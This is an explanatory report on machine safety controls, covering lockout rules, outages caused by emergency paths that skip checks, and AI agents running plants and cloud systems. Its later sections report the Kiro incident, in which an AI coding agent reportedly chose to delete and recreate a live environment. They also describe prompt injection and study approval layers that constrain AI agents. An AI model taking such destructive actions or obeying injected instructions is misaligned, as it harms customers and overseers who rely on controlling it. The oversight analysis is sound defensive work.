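### The case for software controls

The lockout rule is based largely on a 1982 standard from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). In 2014 the committee in charge of that standard concluded that advanced controls could help where lockout falls short. OSHA quotes the committee's examples in a request for information in the Federal Register (2019). Some tasks need power, as freeing the robot arm did, and some machines need power to stay in a safe state. Switching a disconnect on and off many times a day can also add risks.

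ANSI's revised 2016 standard keeps lockout as the primary method. But an employer may use an alternative after documenting the risks and showing that it protects people effectively.

OSHA also listed supporters' claims that control devices are faster than lockout, cause less downtime, and avoid clearing a computer-controlled machine's programming, which can happen when a lockout cuts its power. Supporters also say workers are more willing to use them, and this matters most for safety. A technician who clears jams thirty times a shift is likely to skip a ten-minute lockout at some point and work without its protection.

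Many robots can make a monitored stop, in which the motors keep their power while a separate safety circuit checks that the arm stays still and cuts the power if it moves. The arm keeps its position and can resume in seconds. Robot standards limit the arm to 250 millimeters per second under manual control, and the pendant has a grip switch that stops the arm if the operator lets go or squeezes hard in panic. These protections would not have helped in Ionia unless they had also covered the neighboring robots.

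OSHA has accepted a control circuit in place of lockout at least once. In April 2016 it granted Nucor Steel Connecticut a permanent variance, an individual exception to a rule, for grinding the rolls of a steel rod mill. Nucor's system used a trapped key. In such systems, a worker can remove the key only after turning it to "off", and the machine cannot restart until the key is back. The Nucor key went into a group lockbox. At most plants that use one, every worker puts a personal padlock on the box.

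OSHA examined the complete system and found that the exposed workers kept personal control over the restart. They could check the shutdown by trying to start the machine, and supervisors could easily tell who was working on it. If a relay's contacts welded shut, the system would alert people and go to a safe state. OSHA also judged that the system resisted bypassing as well as full lockout does, but the variance covers only this one task.

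In effect, Nucor replaced the mechanical switch but kept the worker's key. With an ordinary password or an on-screen "inspection mode," by contrast, someone else can usually log in and end the hold while the inspector is still inside.

### The case against

When OSHA wrote the rule in 1989, it rejected control circuits because a failed component, a program error, magnetic interference, an electrical surge, or poor use or maintenance could defeat them. Thirty years later it asked whether new technology had resolved these concerns.

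A modern safety circuit commonly has two channels that check each other, so if one fails, the circuit stops the machine. This protects against many component failures and much interference, but does little about a program error that both channels share.

OSHA also asked whether a control device could fail while its display still showed safe conditions. A green light can mislead in this way, as the valve light at Three Mile Island did. With a disconnect switch, the worker can often see the open contacts, or at least the position of the handle. OSHA's questions also covered malware and tampering with robot software. An intruder on the plant's network might remove a software hold from anywhere, but would have to be at the machine with bolt cutters to remove a padlock.

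A worker using a padlock can also make mistakes, such as locking the wrong switch or missing a second power supply. Such a mistake usually affects one job, whereas an error in a program is present every time someone enters any copy of the machine.

In 2019, OSHA believed that employers typically used control devices for jobs like setting up a machine, which go beyond the exception for small adjustments but don't involve taking much apart or entering places that are hard to leave quickly. Work inside the imaginary pump would not be this kind of job.

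### What performance levels d and e promise

Engineers rate safety controls by how often they fail dangerously, meaning in a way that stops them from protecting people. The international standard ISO 13849-1 defines five performance levels, from a to e, and designers generally choose d or e where a failure could kill or maim.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | One control in constant use fails dangerously about once in |
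|---|---|---|
| d | From $10^{-7}$ to just under $10^{-6}$ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | From $10^{-8}$ to just under $10^{-7}$ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

A year has 8,760 hours, so a company with 1,000 controls should expect about nine dangerous failures a year if they are at the weak end of level d, and about one if they are at the weak end of level e. A failure injures someone only if a person relies on the control before anyone notices the fault.

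These failure rates look low next to how often people skip safeguards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that technicians enter a machine 1,000 times a year. Padlocks never fail, but technicians skip them on 5 percent of entries, which leaves 50 unprotected. An interlocked gate is quick to use, so they bypass it only 5 times a year. Its electronics, at the weak end of level d, fail about once in 114 years. Even if each failure went unnoticed for a whole year and left all 1,000 entries unprotected, failures would add an average of about nine unprotected entries a year. The gate would therefore leave roughly 14 entries a year unprotected, compared with 50 for the padlock.

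Now suppose the designer made a mistake on one line in 20, so that the gate leaves a neighboring robot running. Nearly every entry on those lines is unprotected, which adds about 50 unprotected entries a year to the average and makes the gate worse than the padlock. In this example the two do equally well when about 3.6 percent of lines have such a mistake, so the choice depends on how common these mistakes are, which the performance level does not include.

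ISO 13849-1 requires designers to take precautions against design and software errors, but the failure rate mainly measures random hardware failures. In Ionia, Holbrook would still have died even if the button and the door had met level e, because the program was written to stop zone 150 and keep zones 130 and 140 running.

Reprogramming is another gap, because a control is rated for a particular design. The Ionia line had a safer program within hours, and someone under pressure to raise output could change it back just as fast. The circuit's relays and calculated failure rate would be the same with either program. A plant can reduce this risk by restricting who may edit the safety program and by retesting the hold, including what the neighboring machines do, after every change.

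The rate also covers only commands that pass through the control. If a contractor later connects a remote-start system directly to the contactor, the gate's electronics may work perfectly and still fail to stop its commands. The padlock's clearest advantage is that it works against senders that did not exist when engineers designed the machine, which could include an AI agent that a plant adds to an old control system.

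### Will OSHA change the rule?

OSHA first tried to broaden its lockout rule. In 1996 a federal appeals court had ruled that it did not apply to General Motors machines whose alarms and delays gave workers time to get clear, because their start was not "unexpected". In 2016 OSHA proposed deleting that word from the rule. The law firm Haynes Boone (2016) objected that OSHA was presenting a substantive change as housekeeping, and that it would be harder for employers to show that automated controls can effectively replace lockout. Bruce Main, who chaired an ANSI machine-safety standard, told Packaging World that the change would rule out controls designed for safe and quick access.

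OSHA left the word in place in May 2019 and published its request for information the same month. Safety+Health's *Lockout/tagout update now “long-term” action in latest regulatory agenda* (2023) reported that OSHA had moved the update to its long-term list, with a proposal due in August 2024.

The project returned to the active list in 2026. Safety+Health's *Trump administration issues latest regulatory agenda* (2026) reports that the July 3 federal agenda set November as the target for a proposed rule, which would probably cover computer-based controls. In its *2026 Regulatory Plan* (2026), the Department of Labor promises to recognize technologies "that both improve safety and reduce costs". SAFTENG's *OSHA Plans to submit another NPRM for LOTO in November* reproduces the agenda entry, in which OSHA classifies the proposal as deregulatory and argues that the current rule "significantly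 and unjustifiably impedes technological innovation". The entry lists the risks, costs and benefits as still under development, so OSHA chose the direction of the change before publishing any estimate of how many workers it might protect or endanger.

The proposal does not seem to have appeared by late November. David Kopf's *Regulatory Updates in 2027* (Occupational Health & Safety, November 24, 2026) highlights chemical labeling, first aid, helmets, electrical safety and heat, but not lockout. After OSHA publishes a proposal, it must still take public comments and write a final rule, so the 1989 requirements will apply for some time. An employer who wants to use a control circuit for work that requires lockout still needs a variance like Nucor's.

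Supporters of the change include companies such as 3E, which sells compliance services and argues that workplaces have outgrown the lock on a disconnect switch. Lockout was the fourth most cited OSHA standard in fiscal 2025, according to Safety+Health, possibly because employers find the rule hard to follow. Occupational Health & Safety's *Lockout/Tagout's Evidence Gap* (2026) attributes over 70 percent of the 4,771 violations it analyzed to missing paperwork, not missing locks. An inspector can spot a missing written procedure on any visit but can catch a missing padlock only while someone is working on the machine, so the citations probably understate how often workers skip the lock.

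Software could help with the paperwork by recording every entry and exit automatically, but a plant can get that benefit under the current rule by adding the recording to its padlocks. Changing the rule matters mainly for jobs that need power, such as freeing the robot arm, and for jobs so short and frequent that workers skip the lock. For those jobs, the most important details in the proposal will be whether the exposed worker keeps a physical key, which neighboring machines the hold must cover, and who may change the program afterward.

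## What goes wrong when an urgent change skips the usual checks?

The new program at the Ionia plant affected only one robot line. On a large computer network, an engineer can change the settings of every machine within seconds, and a mistake spreads just as fast. On December 5, 2025, the internet company Cloudflare disrupted more than a quarter of its web traffic this way while trying to protect its customers from attackers.

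Cloudflare's servers sit between websites and their visitors, speeding up delivery and filtering out malicious requests. The company routes roughly a fifth of the world's web traffic, according to Tech Times' *Cloudflare Outage* (2026).

### Two changes on one morning

Two days before the outage, the developers of React, a popular set of tools for building websites, disclosed a flaw that let an attacker run code on a vulnerable server by sending it a single web request, without a password. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* reports that attackers began trying this within hours.

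Cloudflare's firewall, which filters requests, held up to 128 kilobytes of each request in memory for checking. Sites built with one common React toolkit accept up to 1 megabyte by default, so an attacker could presumably hide the harmful part of a request beyond the part the firewall checked. Cloudflare (2025) explained on the day of the outage that its engineers were raising the limit to 1 megabyte. They used a staged rollout, which releases a change to a small part of a system first and widens it only if no fault appears.

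During the rollout, the engineers noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger size. Customers' traffic did not depend on the tool, so they switched it off using a different system, which sends new settings to every server within seconds rather than in stages. The command went through a killswitch, an emergency off-switch for malfunctioning firewall rules. Cloudflare had used the killswitch several times before, and the engineers followed the written procedure for it.

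A firewall rule selects certain requests and applies an action to them, such as blocking or logging. The "execute" action runs a second set of rules and collects the results. The test tool relied on an "execute" rule, and nobody had ever used the killswitch on one. The killswitch skipped the rule correctly, but a later step in the program still tried to use the missing results and failed, so the server sent visitors an error page instead of the website. The programming mistake had been there for many years.

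The error hit only customers on an older version of Cloudflare's software who also used its standard firewall rules, but those customers accounted for about 28 percent of its web traffic. The change went out at 8:47 a.m. universal time and reached the whole network within a minute. Automated alerts led the engineers to declare an incident at 8:50. They reversed the change at 9:11, and traffic was back to normal a minute later. If they had sent the change to 1 percent of servers first, it would have broken roughly 0.3 percent of traffic.

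Only the larger memory limit was urgent, and engineers rolled it out in stages. They could have switched off the test tool in stages too. They probably used the killswitch because it was the standard way to disable a rule. As with the override at Vanderbilt, the faster method saved little time that mattered.

### Why an emergency path keeps its faults

Cloudflare releases software through its ordinary path several times a day, first to its own employees, then to some of its free users, and later to everyone else. One of its systems went through more than 50 deployments in a single week in spring 2026. If that path has a fault, somebody will probably run into it soon, and few customers will notice. A killswitch may run only a few times a year, so a fault in it can stay hidden for years and then appear on every server at once, often while the staff are busy with another problem.

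The killswitch's good record was misleading because it came only from other types of rule. Cloudflare's report lists four actions that a rule can take, so testing the killswitch on each would have been a small job compared with the exhaustive tests that the NRC asks for on priority modules. An off-switch for AI systems could fail in the same way if nobody had tested it on every kind of system it was meant to stop.

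Switching something off is also less safe than it looks. "Off" is usually the safe state for a machine, but Cloudflare had never run its network with an "execute" rule switched off. The closest it had to a safe state was the working configuration from a minute earlier, which it restored by reversing the change.

The company had already had a worse outage, which Prince (2025) described in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*. A database change doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare uses to recognize bots. Servers all over the world loaded the file, which exceeded a fixed limit in their software, and much of the network failed for more than two hours. Cloudflare sent the file to every server every few minutes because attackers change their methods quickly. Prince's list of follow-up work included "enabling more global kill switches", and 17 days after the first outage a global killswitch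 triggered the second. Killswitches are still worth having, but each one adds rarely used code that acts on every server.

### The same gap at CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes an earlier case. CrowdStrike sells software that watches customers' computers for intruders, and it updated that software in two ways. It tested new versions of the program extensively, then released them to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Files that specified new attack techniques for the program to look for went out faster, after an automatic check but without a staged release.

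On July 19, 2024, one of those files contained an error. The checking program missed it because the program itself had a bug, and Windows computers that loaded the file crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had crashed.

The file was part of regular operations, meant to collect data on possible new techniques. As at Cloudflare, the fast path was used for work that could have waited. Four earlier files of the same type had caused no trouble, and CrowdStrike lists that record among its reasons for trusting the new one. The company promised to release such files in stages, and its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) reports that it had added more stages and checks by early August.

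### What Cloudflare changed

Two weeks after the December outage, Cloudflare concluded in its plan *Code Orange* (2025) that the ability to change its whole network almost instantly is useful but "rarely necessary". On May 1, the company announced in *Code Orange* (2026) that the work was complete. Most internal configuration changes now go through a tool called Snapstone, which packages the new settings, releases them gradually while monitoring the network's health, and reverses them automatically if something goes wrong. Engineers can use it for any type of setting, including switches like the one that failed in December.

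Cloudflare also changed what happens when a server receives settings it cannot use. Where possible, the server now keeps the last settings that worked. If it has none, it either lets requests through with some functions missing (failing open) or refuses them (failing closed). Neither is always safer. In December, failing open would have done no harm because the missing rules only tested new filters, but a firewall that fails open during an attack also lets the attackers in.

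The repair caused its own outage. Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that Cloudflare was automating the risky manual job of removing blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted on its network. A cleanup program queried the address database for the blocks awaiting deletion, but an error in the query made the database return every block, and the program began deleting them all.

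The program worked through the list gradually, so when an engineer stopped it 50 minutes later, it had withdrawn only about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks. Restoring them all took several more hours. No monitor had stopped the program automatically, and Cloudflare planned a circuit breaker to stop changes that happen too fast or too broadly. Hochstein (2026), in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, points out that a known risk remains until the fix is ready, however hard people are working on it. The same was true in December, when Cloudflare had already told customers that it would limit how far a single update could spread.

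### Why give more people emergency access?

While restricting its path for instant changes, Cloudflare expanded break-glass access, an emergency permission that lets staff act when the normal approval route is unavailable. Previously, only a handful of people had this access, and it opened few tools. The company protects its internal tools with its own security products, so a network failure can lock out the engineers who need to repair it. In both outages, security controls kept staff from tools they needed. On November 18, many customers also could not log in to change their settings, because the login page depended on a Cloudflare product that had failed.

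Cloudflare reviewed which tools its engineers need in an outage and built backup ways to authorize them for 18 key services. After exercises with small teams, more than 200 people took part in a drill on April 7, 2026. Because emergency paths otherwise get little regular use, drills can reveal problems such as an expired password or a missing permission. They also teach people the steps before they have to follow them under pressure.

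Limiting how many servers a configuration change reaches at once is consistent with widening break-glass access, which determines who can get to the controls. An engineer who logs in by the emergency route can still release a change in stages. The air hose at Illiopolis bypassed both kinds of limit, because any worker could pick it up and it opened the valve at any pressure.

Wider access should also shorten outages. In December, 21 of the outage's 25 minutes passed between the declaration of the incident and the reversal, and Cloudflare blamed blocked access for part of the delay in both outages. But wider access also gives an intruder more accounts to steal, and more employees could misuse their permission. Permissions that expire after a few hours and a log entry for each use would reduce these risks.

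### How long can a defense wait?

The strongest reason to keep an instant path is an attack already under way. In the eight days or so after the React flaw became public, Cloudflare's rules against it registered 582 million hits, an average of more than 200,000 every five minutes, though many came from scanners only looking for vulnerable servers. Similar pressure returned on November 17, 2026, when a critical flaw in Java became public and Microsoft's *azure front door* page offered customers firewall measures against it.

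One compromise is to send an urgent change to 1 percent of servers for five minutes and then, if nothing breaks, to the rest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one urgent change in 200 has a fault that would cause a 25-minute outage if it reached every server, and that the five-minute trial would reveal it. Checking all 200 changes delays the protection they provide by 1,000 minutes in total and prevents one 25-minute outage. The check is therefore worthwhile if a minute of outage does more than 40 times as much harm as a minute of delay.

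The larger memory limit in December could probably have waited for the usual checks. Cloudflare already had rules against the React attack, and 99 percent of the requests that triggered them were smaller than 67 kilobytes, well within the old limit. The real share of large attacks may have been higher, since the firewall could miss harmful content beyond the limit. Even so, waiting five more minutes after two days would have added little risk, whereas the outage made customers' sites unreachable.

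Delaying a new rule by a minute could do far more harm if no existing rule stops the attack. A one-minute check would lower the threshold from 40 to 8, provided the fault shows up within that minute.

| Change | Possible route |
|---|---|
| Switching off an internal test tool | Normal stages, over hours |
| New rule against an attack under way | Five minutes on 1 percent of servers, then everywhere |
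| Return to settings that worked an hour ago | Everywhere at once |

Staging slows every deployment, even when nobody is attacking, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* argues that smaller companies often have more to gain from fast changes. In physical facilities, staging also depends on having several similar units. A company with 500 identical air-conditioning units can try a new setting on five of them, but a plant with one reactor would have to try the change on a simulator or a spare controller.

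A short check also finds only faults that appear quickly. Microsoft's Azure Front Door, which does much the same job as Cloudflare's network, sent out customers' settings in stages that covered the world in about 5 to 10 minutes. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, describe how faulty settings passed every stage on October 29, 2025. The fault appeared only in a cleanup step that ran after the health checks, when the settings were already on servers everywhere. The faulty settings had also replaced the saved "last known good" copy, so even a return to old settings needs some care.

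A staged rollout can also miss faults in code that does not run during the rollout. Willison (2025) quotes Google's report on an outage in June 2025. Google had released new code region by region, but the faulty part did not run until two weeks later, when a policy change triggered it. That change spread worldwide within seconds.

After the October outages, Microsoft slowed its rollout to about 45 minutes and changed its software so that faults of this kind show up within 10 seconds at each stage. It also gave every server a separate process that loads new settings first and handles no customer traffic. In a January 2026 drill, engineers deliberately sent out faulty settings. The process crashed as intended, the update stopped within about five seconds, and customers noticed nothing. By March, Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) reported in *Azure Front Door* that the rollout was down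 to about 20 minutes and that they were aiming for 15. Making faults appear sooner is probably a better way to gain speed than skipping the check.

People can bypass a working check. On October 9, Microsoft's protection system blocked some faulty settings, but engineers then bypassed it while cleaning up stuck data by hand. The settings spread beyond the test sites and disrupted service, mainly in Europe and Africa. Microsoft has since required cleanup work to pass through the same stages as any other change. An emergency can justify shortening the first stage, but letting staff skip it recreates the original problem, because people can misjudge what is urgent or harmless.

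Skipping the usual checks is easiest to justify when the whole network is already down, because a bad change can do little more damage. Even so, on November 18 Cloudflare's engineers confirmed that the old bot file worked before sending it to every server. They finished the test at 2:24 p.m., nearly three hours after the first errors, and most traffic was flowing again by 2:30.

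## What changes when an AI system issues the commands?

Ordinary software caused the Cloudflare and CrowdStrike outages, and engineers could trace each fault to particular code or data. An AI system can send commands that nobody wrote in advance, and its makers may be unable to explain why it chose them. Some plants now let AI adjust their equipment directly.

### Learning agents at a gas plant

Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, announced in October that several AI agents were controlling the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas at Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia. These gases include hydrogen sulfide, which killed two people at the Texas pump station. A solvent containing amine absorbs the gases, and steam then heats the solvent to drive them off so that the plant can reuse it. Too little solvent or steam leaves toxic gas in the product, and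 too much wastes energy.

These agents learned by reinforcement learning, trying out commands and receiving a score for the results. According to Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents*, Yokogawa expects such a system to handle, to some extent, situations it has never encountered. Yokogawa first trained and tested the agents on a simulator of the plant, where a bad command could do no harm. Engineer Live's *AI agency* reports that the company then introduced them to the live unit one part at a time. Yokogawa connected them to the plant's existing control system and left the safety and interlock functions in place. If an agent pushes a pressure too high, the ordinary shutdown should still act.

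Engineer Live reports savings of 10 to 15 percent in amine and steam and about 5 percent in power. Petroleum Australia calls these initial results, and Hydrocarbon Engineering says a detailed evaluation was still under way. The figures come from the companies that built and bought the system, and Engineer Live does not say which period they used for comparison. Cooler weather or gas with less acid in it would also have reduced steam use, so it is hard to tell how much of the saving came from the agents.

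The arrangement at Fadhili has the same gap as a learned controller behind a nuclear priority module. The safety system acts only on dangers it measures, such as high pressure, and its instruments usually do not detect a technician working inside a vessel. Engineer Live does not explain what the agents do about equipment that staff have taken out of service.

### What the cyber agencies recommend

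In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries issued joint advice on this kind of system, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. CISA, the US agency that helps protect critical infrastructure, and Australia's cyber security center wrote it in collaboration with the other seven. It covers learned controllers, large language models (the technology behind chatbots) and AI agents. The advice is voluntary.

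The agencies recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment when no person takes part in the decision as a "human in the loop". They worry about safety and delays, and warn that a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They are stricter about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

Asking a person to approve every command would not work at a plant like Fadhili. If an agent adjusted each of ten valves once a minute, it would issue 14,400 commands a day, and approving them at five seconds each would take 20 hours. The person would soon be approving commands without checking them. It is more practical for people to approve a range for each valve in advance and decide individually only on commands outside it.

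Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, distinguish a human "in the loop", who must approve an action before the system can proceed, from a human "on the loop", who watches and can interrupt. They recommend the first for decisions with serious consequences, such as restoring service after an outage, and the second for steady operation. They accept full automation for actions that leave no time for either, such as balancing the load on a power grid within milliseconds, if engineers build safety limits and fallbacks into the system. They want people to set the goals and limits in a crisis, because an AI system trained on past data may fail in a situation unlike any in that data.

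Fadhili seems to have people on the loop, since Engineer Live describes autonomous control there with far fewer manual interventions. The agencies might accept that, because they ask operators to limit autonomous control but do not rule it out.

The agencies also recommend thresholds at which a plant falls back to non-AI control. The right threshold depends on how quickly conditions can become unsafe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vessel shuts down at 80 bar of pressure and that the worst command the AI can send raises the pressure by half a bar a minute. If the ordinary controller needs six minutes to take over and stop the rise, the pressure can climb by three bar, so the plant has to switch at 77 bar or lower. If a person first has to notice the problem and make the switch, which takes another 15 minutes, the pressure can climb by 10.5 bar, and the limit drops to 69.5 bar. A lower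 threshold also triggers more unnecessary switches, which reduces the savings that justified using the AI.

The threshold should use a different sensor from the one the AI relies on. On the 737 MAX, the faulty sensor was the software's only evidence of danger, so a threshold based on that sensor would not have helped. CISA and its partners suggest alternative sensors as one way to involve a person when AI is changing the control logic.

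Fallback also requires operators who can still run the plant by hand. The agencies warn that people who rely heavily on AI may lose that skill. The drop in manual interventions at Fadhili saves work but gives operators less practice. Regular periods of manual or conventional control, like Cloudflare's drills for emergency access, would help operators keep the skill.

The agencies also want the log to record the AI under a separate identity from people and machines. This keeps the log accurate and lets the plant give the AI fewer permissions than the person it works for. Amazon had not limited its AI's permissions in this way when an outage hit its cloud business the same month.

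### The Kiro outage

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon sells and that its own engineers use. It can write software and, with its user's permission, change running systems. In mid-December 2025, an interruption affected a tool that customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, use to track their spending.

The Financial Times reported on the interruption in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes the report. Engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment" (the setup in which the service runs). The interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the operator's permissions. Such a change would normally have needed a second person's approval,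 but in this case the engineers did not need that approval.

Amazon replied that the cause was "misconfigured access controls" and not AI. It said the interruption was brief, affected one service in one region, and led to no customer inquiries. According to The Decoder, it told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* also reports Amazon's argument that AI's involvement was a coincidence, since any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Kiro asks for authorization before it acts unless the user configures it differently.

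The Financial Times also linked a second incident to another Amazon coding assistant. Amazon called the claim that this incident affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

The two accounts of the December outage can be reconciled, because the Financial Times described which command the agent chose, while Amazon explained why the command went through. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion. Amazon's public reply also doesn't give a duration. Both accounts are open to doubt, since the newspaper's sources were anonymous and Amazon has a commercial interest in Kiro's reputation.

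Amazon is probably right that the outage could not have happened without the wrong permissions. Its remedy, mandatory peer review for access to live systems, fits this explanation. But its "not AI" explanation goes too far if the agent did delete the environment. An engineer with the same permissions could also have deleted it, but might have tried a smaller repair first. The agent's judgment affects how often it makes bad choices, even though permissions determine how much damage those choices can do.

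The Decoder also reports Amazon's statement that it had seen no evidence of mistakes being more common with AI tools. Even if agents make no more mistakes per command, they can cause more mistakes overall by sending many more commands. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 engineers each send 20 commands a day to live systems and that one command in a million is destructive. A destructive command then occurs every 50 days on average. If each engineer's agent sends 500 commands a day with the same error rate, one occurs every two days. A permission check that blocks 99 percent of destructive commands would reduce this to one every 200 days, a lower rate than the engineers' without the check.

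Amazon's retail website had several outages in one week in early 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents. According to CNBC, Amazon deleted the reference before a meeting about the outages. Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that one, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

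If Amazon's description is accurate, the engineer made the change, so a human was literally in the loop. That did not help, because the engineer either had no independent way to notice the error or did not use one. A worker carrying both keys at Delaware City was in a similar position. Amazon also acknowledged that its systems let the mistake spread further than it should have, so a staged rollout might have helped more than another approval.

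### Where should the approval rule sit?

An operator who wants an AI agent to ask before deleting anything can put that rule in different places. The simplest is the agent's written instructions. Suppose an engineer has told an agent "ask before you delete anything" and then asks it to repair a broken service:

1. The agent reads the instruction together with the error messages, the program code and the engineer's request.
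2. It works out a repair, which may include deleting the service's environment and building a new one.
3. It should now ask for permission. Most of the time it probably does, but it might treat "recreate" as something other than "delete", or give more weight to the request for a quick repair.
4. If it does not ask, it sends the delete command under the engineer's account.
5. The cloud service checks whether that account may delete environments. It may, so the service carries out the command.

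The cloud service never received the instruction, so it could not enforce it. An attacker can also exploit this arrangement by hiding instructions in text the agent reads, which security researchers call prompt injection. CISA and its partners list this among the risks of AI in plants, and according to TechTarget, someone found a malicious prompt in an Amazon coding extension in 2025. An analyst at the research firm Forrester told TechTarget that AI guardrails are "suggestions rather than hard boundaries".

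Kiro's default is somewhat stronger because the tool itself asks for permission. But the user can change that setting, and is often the person in a hurry. The rule is strongest when it is built into the system that carries out the command.

| Where the rule is | Who can set it aside | A delete command arrives without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's instructions | Nobody has to, because the agent can simply fail to follow them | The service deletes the environment |
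| Setting in the agent's tool | The user | The tool asks first, unless the user has turned this off |
| Service that executes the command | Whoever manages the service's permissions | The service refuses |

To enforce the rule at the service, the company gives the agent its own account, which can read settings and restart programs but can delete something only with a second person's approval. The service checks for that approval before it carries out a delete command. The agent may still propose the wrong repair, but the service will refuse any deletion that lacks approval.

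The details matter here, as they did with the plastics plants' keys. The approval should name the environment, so that an approval for a test system can't work on the live one. The approver should see the exact command the service has received, since the agent's own summary may leave something out. The agent must not be able to use the approver's account or edit the permissions. The rule has to cover every command with the same effect, because an agent that cannot delete a database may still be able to overwrite every entry in it.

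In an emergency, refusing commands this way can delay a correct repair. If the service is down and the second person is asleep, the agent has to wait. A company can let the agent take actions that are easy to reverse, such as restarting a program or restoring settings that worked an hour ago, and require approval for the rest.

A second person's approval is useful only if that person checks the work. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-checking tools. Ninety-six percent did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48 percent always checked it before submitting it. If agents write more code, reviewers will have more to check, so a company may need fewer, better-chosen approvals.

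### A layer between the agent and the robot

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, apply the same principle to agents that control robots. The agent proposes an action from a list of registered skills, such as grasping an object. A separate program, which they call the governance layer, can allow the request, change it, refuse it or pass it to a person. If the robot shares a room with people, for example, the layer might approve a grasp with less force and at a lower speed. It also monitors the robot during the action and can pause it when someone comes close.

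The layer stores the rules separately from the agent's instructions, so a safety officer can read and change them without retraining or rewriting the agent. It also allows five kinds of human authority, similar to arrangements in older facilities.

| Mode | What the person does | Similar arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Approval required | Approves each action beforehand | Pharmacist's review before a nurse takes a drug |
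| Approval on escalation | Decides only on high-risk cases | Senior operator's approval to depart from a nuclear license |
| Interrupt enabled | Can pause or stop the action at any time | Emergency stop on a machine |
| Takeover enabled | Can take direct control | Pilot's trim switches |
| Review only | Examines the record afterward | Hospital audit of overrides |

A facility can use several of these at once. Prior approval does not help if conditions change halfway through the action, so a robot that needs approval to start should also have a stop button. "Review only" is a poor choice for irreversible actions.

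Qin and colleagues tested the layer in a simulation of a robot arm on a moving base. They compared it with direct control, fixed rules, checks built into each skill, and two designs modeled on earlier systems that screen every request before the action starts. They ran 1,000 trials for each method. In half of them, the agent requested something it was not allowed to do, such as entering a forbidden zone. In the others, something went wrong after the action had started, such as too much force or a person coming close.

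| Method | Forbidden requests blocked | Later violations detected | Violations that continued unsafely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Fixed rules beforehand | 59.5% | 0% | 100% |
| Checks inside each skill | 59.5% | 35.1% | 64.9% |
| Screening of every request (both designs) | 96.2% | 0% | 100% |
| Governance layer | 96.2% | 61.3% | 22.2% |

The layer blocked no more forbidden requests than the two screening designs, which used the same kind of check, but it continued monitoring afterward. It also recovered from 90.7 percent of failures such as a dropped object or a blocked path, compared with 58 percent for the next best method. Across the 1,000 trials, it let through 17 of 507 forbidden requests and refused none of the 493 legitimate ones. Qin and colleagues expect some wrongful refusals in real facilities, because the line between permitted and forbidden actions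 was unusually clear in the simulation.

None of the methods left the rule solely in an agent's written instructions, so the experiment does not measure how much worse that would be. The simulation also drew requests at random, so it did not test an AI model that looks for a way around a refusal. The evidence against relying on the agent's own caution comes instead from a benchmark of robot-controlling language models that Qin and colleagues cite, in which even the most cautious system refused only 10 percent of hazardous tasks.

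The 61.3 percent detection rate is weak evidence of how well real sensors would work, because it mostly reproduces the simulation's inputs. The researchers set the layer's probability of detecting a violation to 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent in four settings, an average of 60 percent. When they set it to 100 percent everywhere, the layer detected 96.4 percent of violations. They warn that greater sensitivity causes more false alarms but do not report how many.

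The layer detected a person near the robot only 24.8 percent of the time, its worst result. It looked for people only in the setting for shared rooms, one of four equally likely settings. The figure is about what one would expect if the layer detected nearly everyone in shared rooms and nobody elsewhere. Wanda Holbrook died because of the same kind of gap at the Ionia plant, where the program kept two zones running because it had no indication that anyone was inside. Better sensors would not fix this if the program ignores their readings wherever it expects no people.

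The 22.2 percent in the last column also seems to leave out most of these cases. The layer missed 38.7 percent of violations, so some of the misses do not count as unsafe continuation. Person-nearby violations made up a sixth of the total, and three-quarters of them, or 12.5 percent of all violations, occurred where the layer was not checking for people. That would account for most of the difference between the two figures. The 38.7 percent is more relevant to an inspector.

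Qin and colleagues also prove that no request can reach the robot without passing the layer's checks. The proof assumes the robot accepts commands only from the layer. Engineers have to ensure this in each installation, and it can stop being true when somebody adds a remote-maintenance connection or leaves an old control panel plugged in. Similarly, the interlock at Illiopolis controlled the valve completely until the worker connected the air hose.

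Their test of human approval used a simulation that drew each approval at random, with no people involved. The layer blocked every unapproved high-risk request, and when the researchers removed the approval gate, every such request went through. This confirms that the gate works as designed, but the test did not measure whether a tired supervisor would make good decisions.

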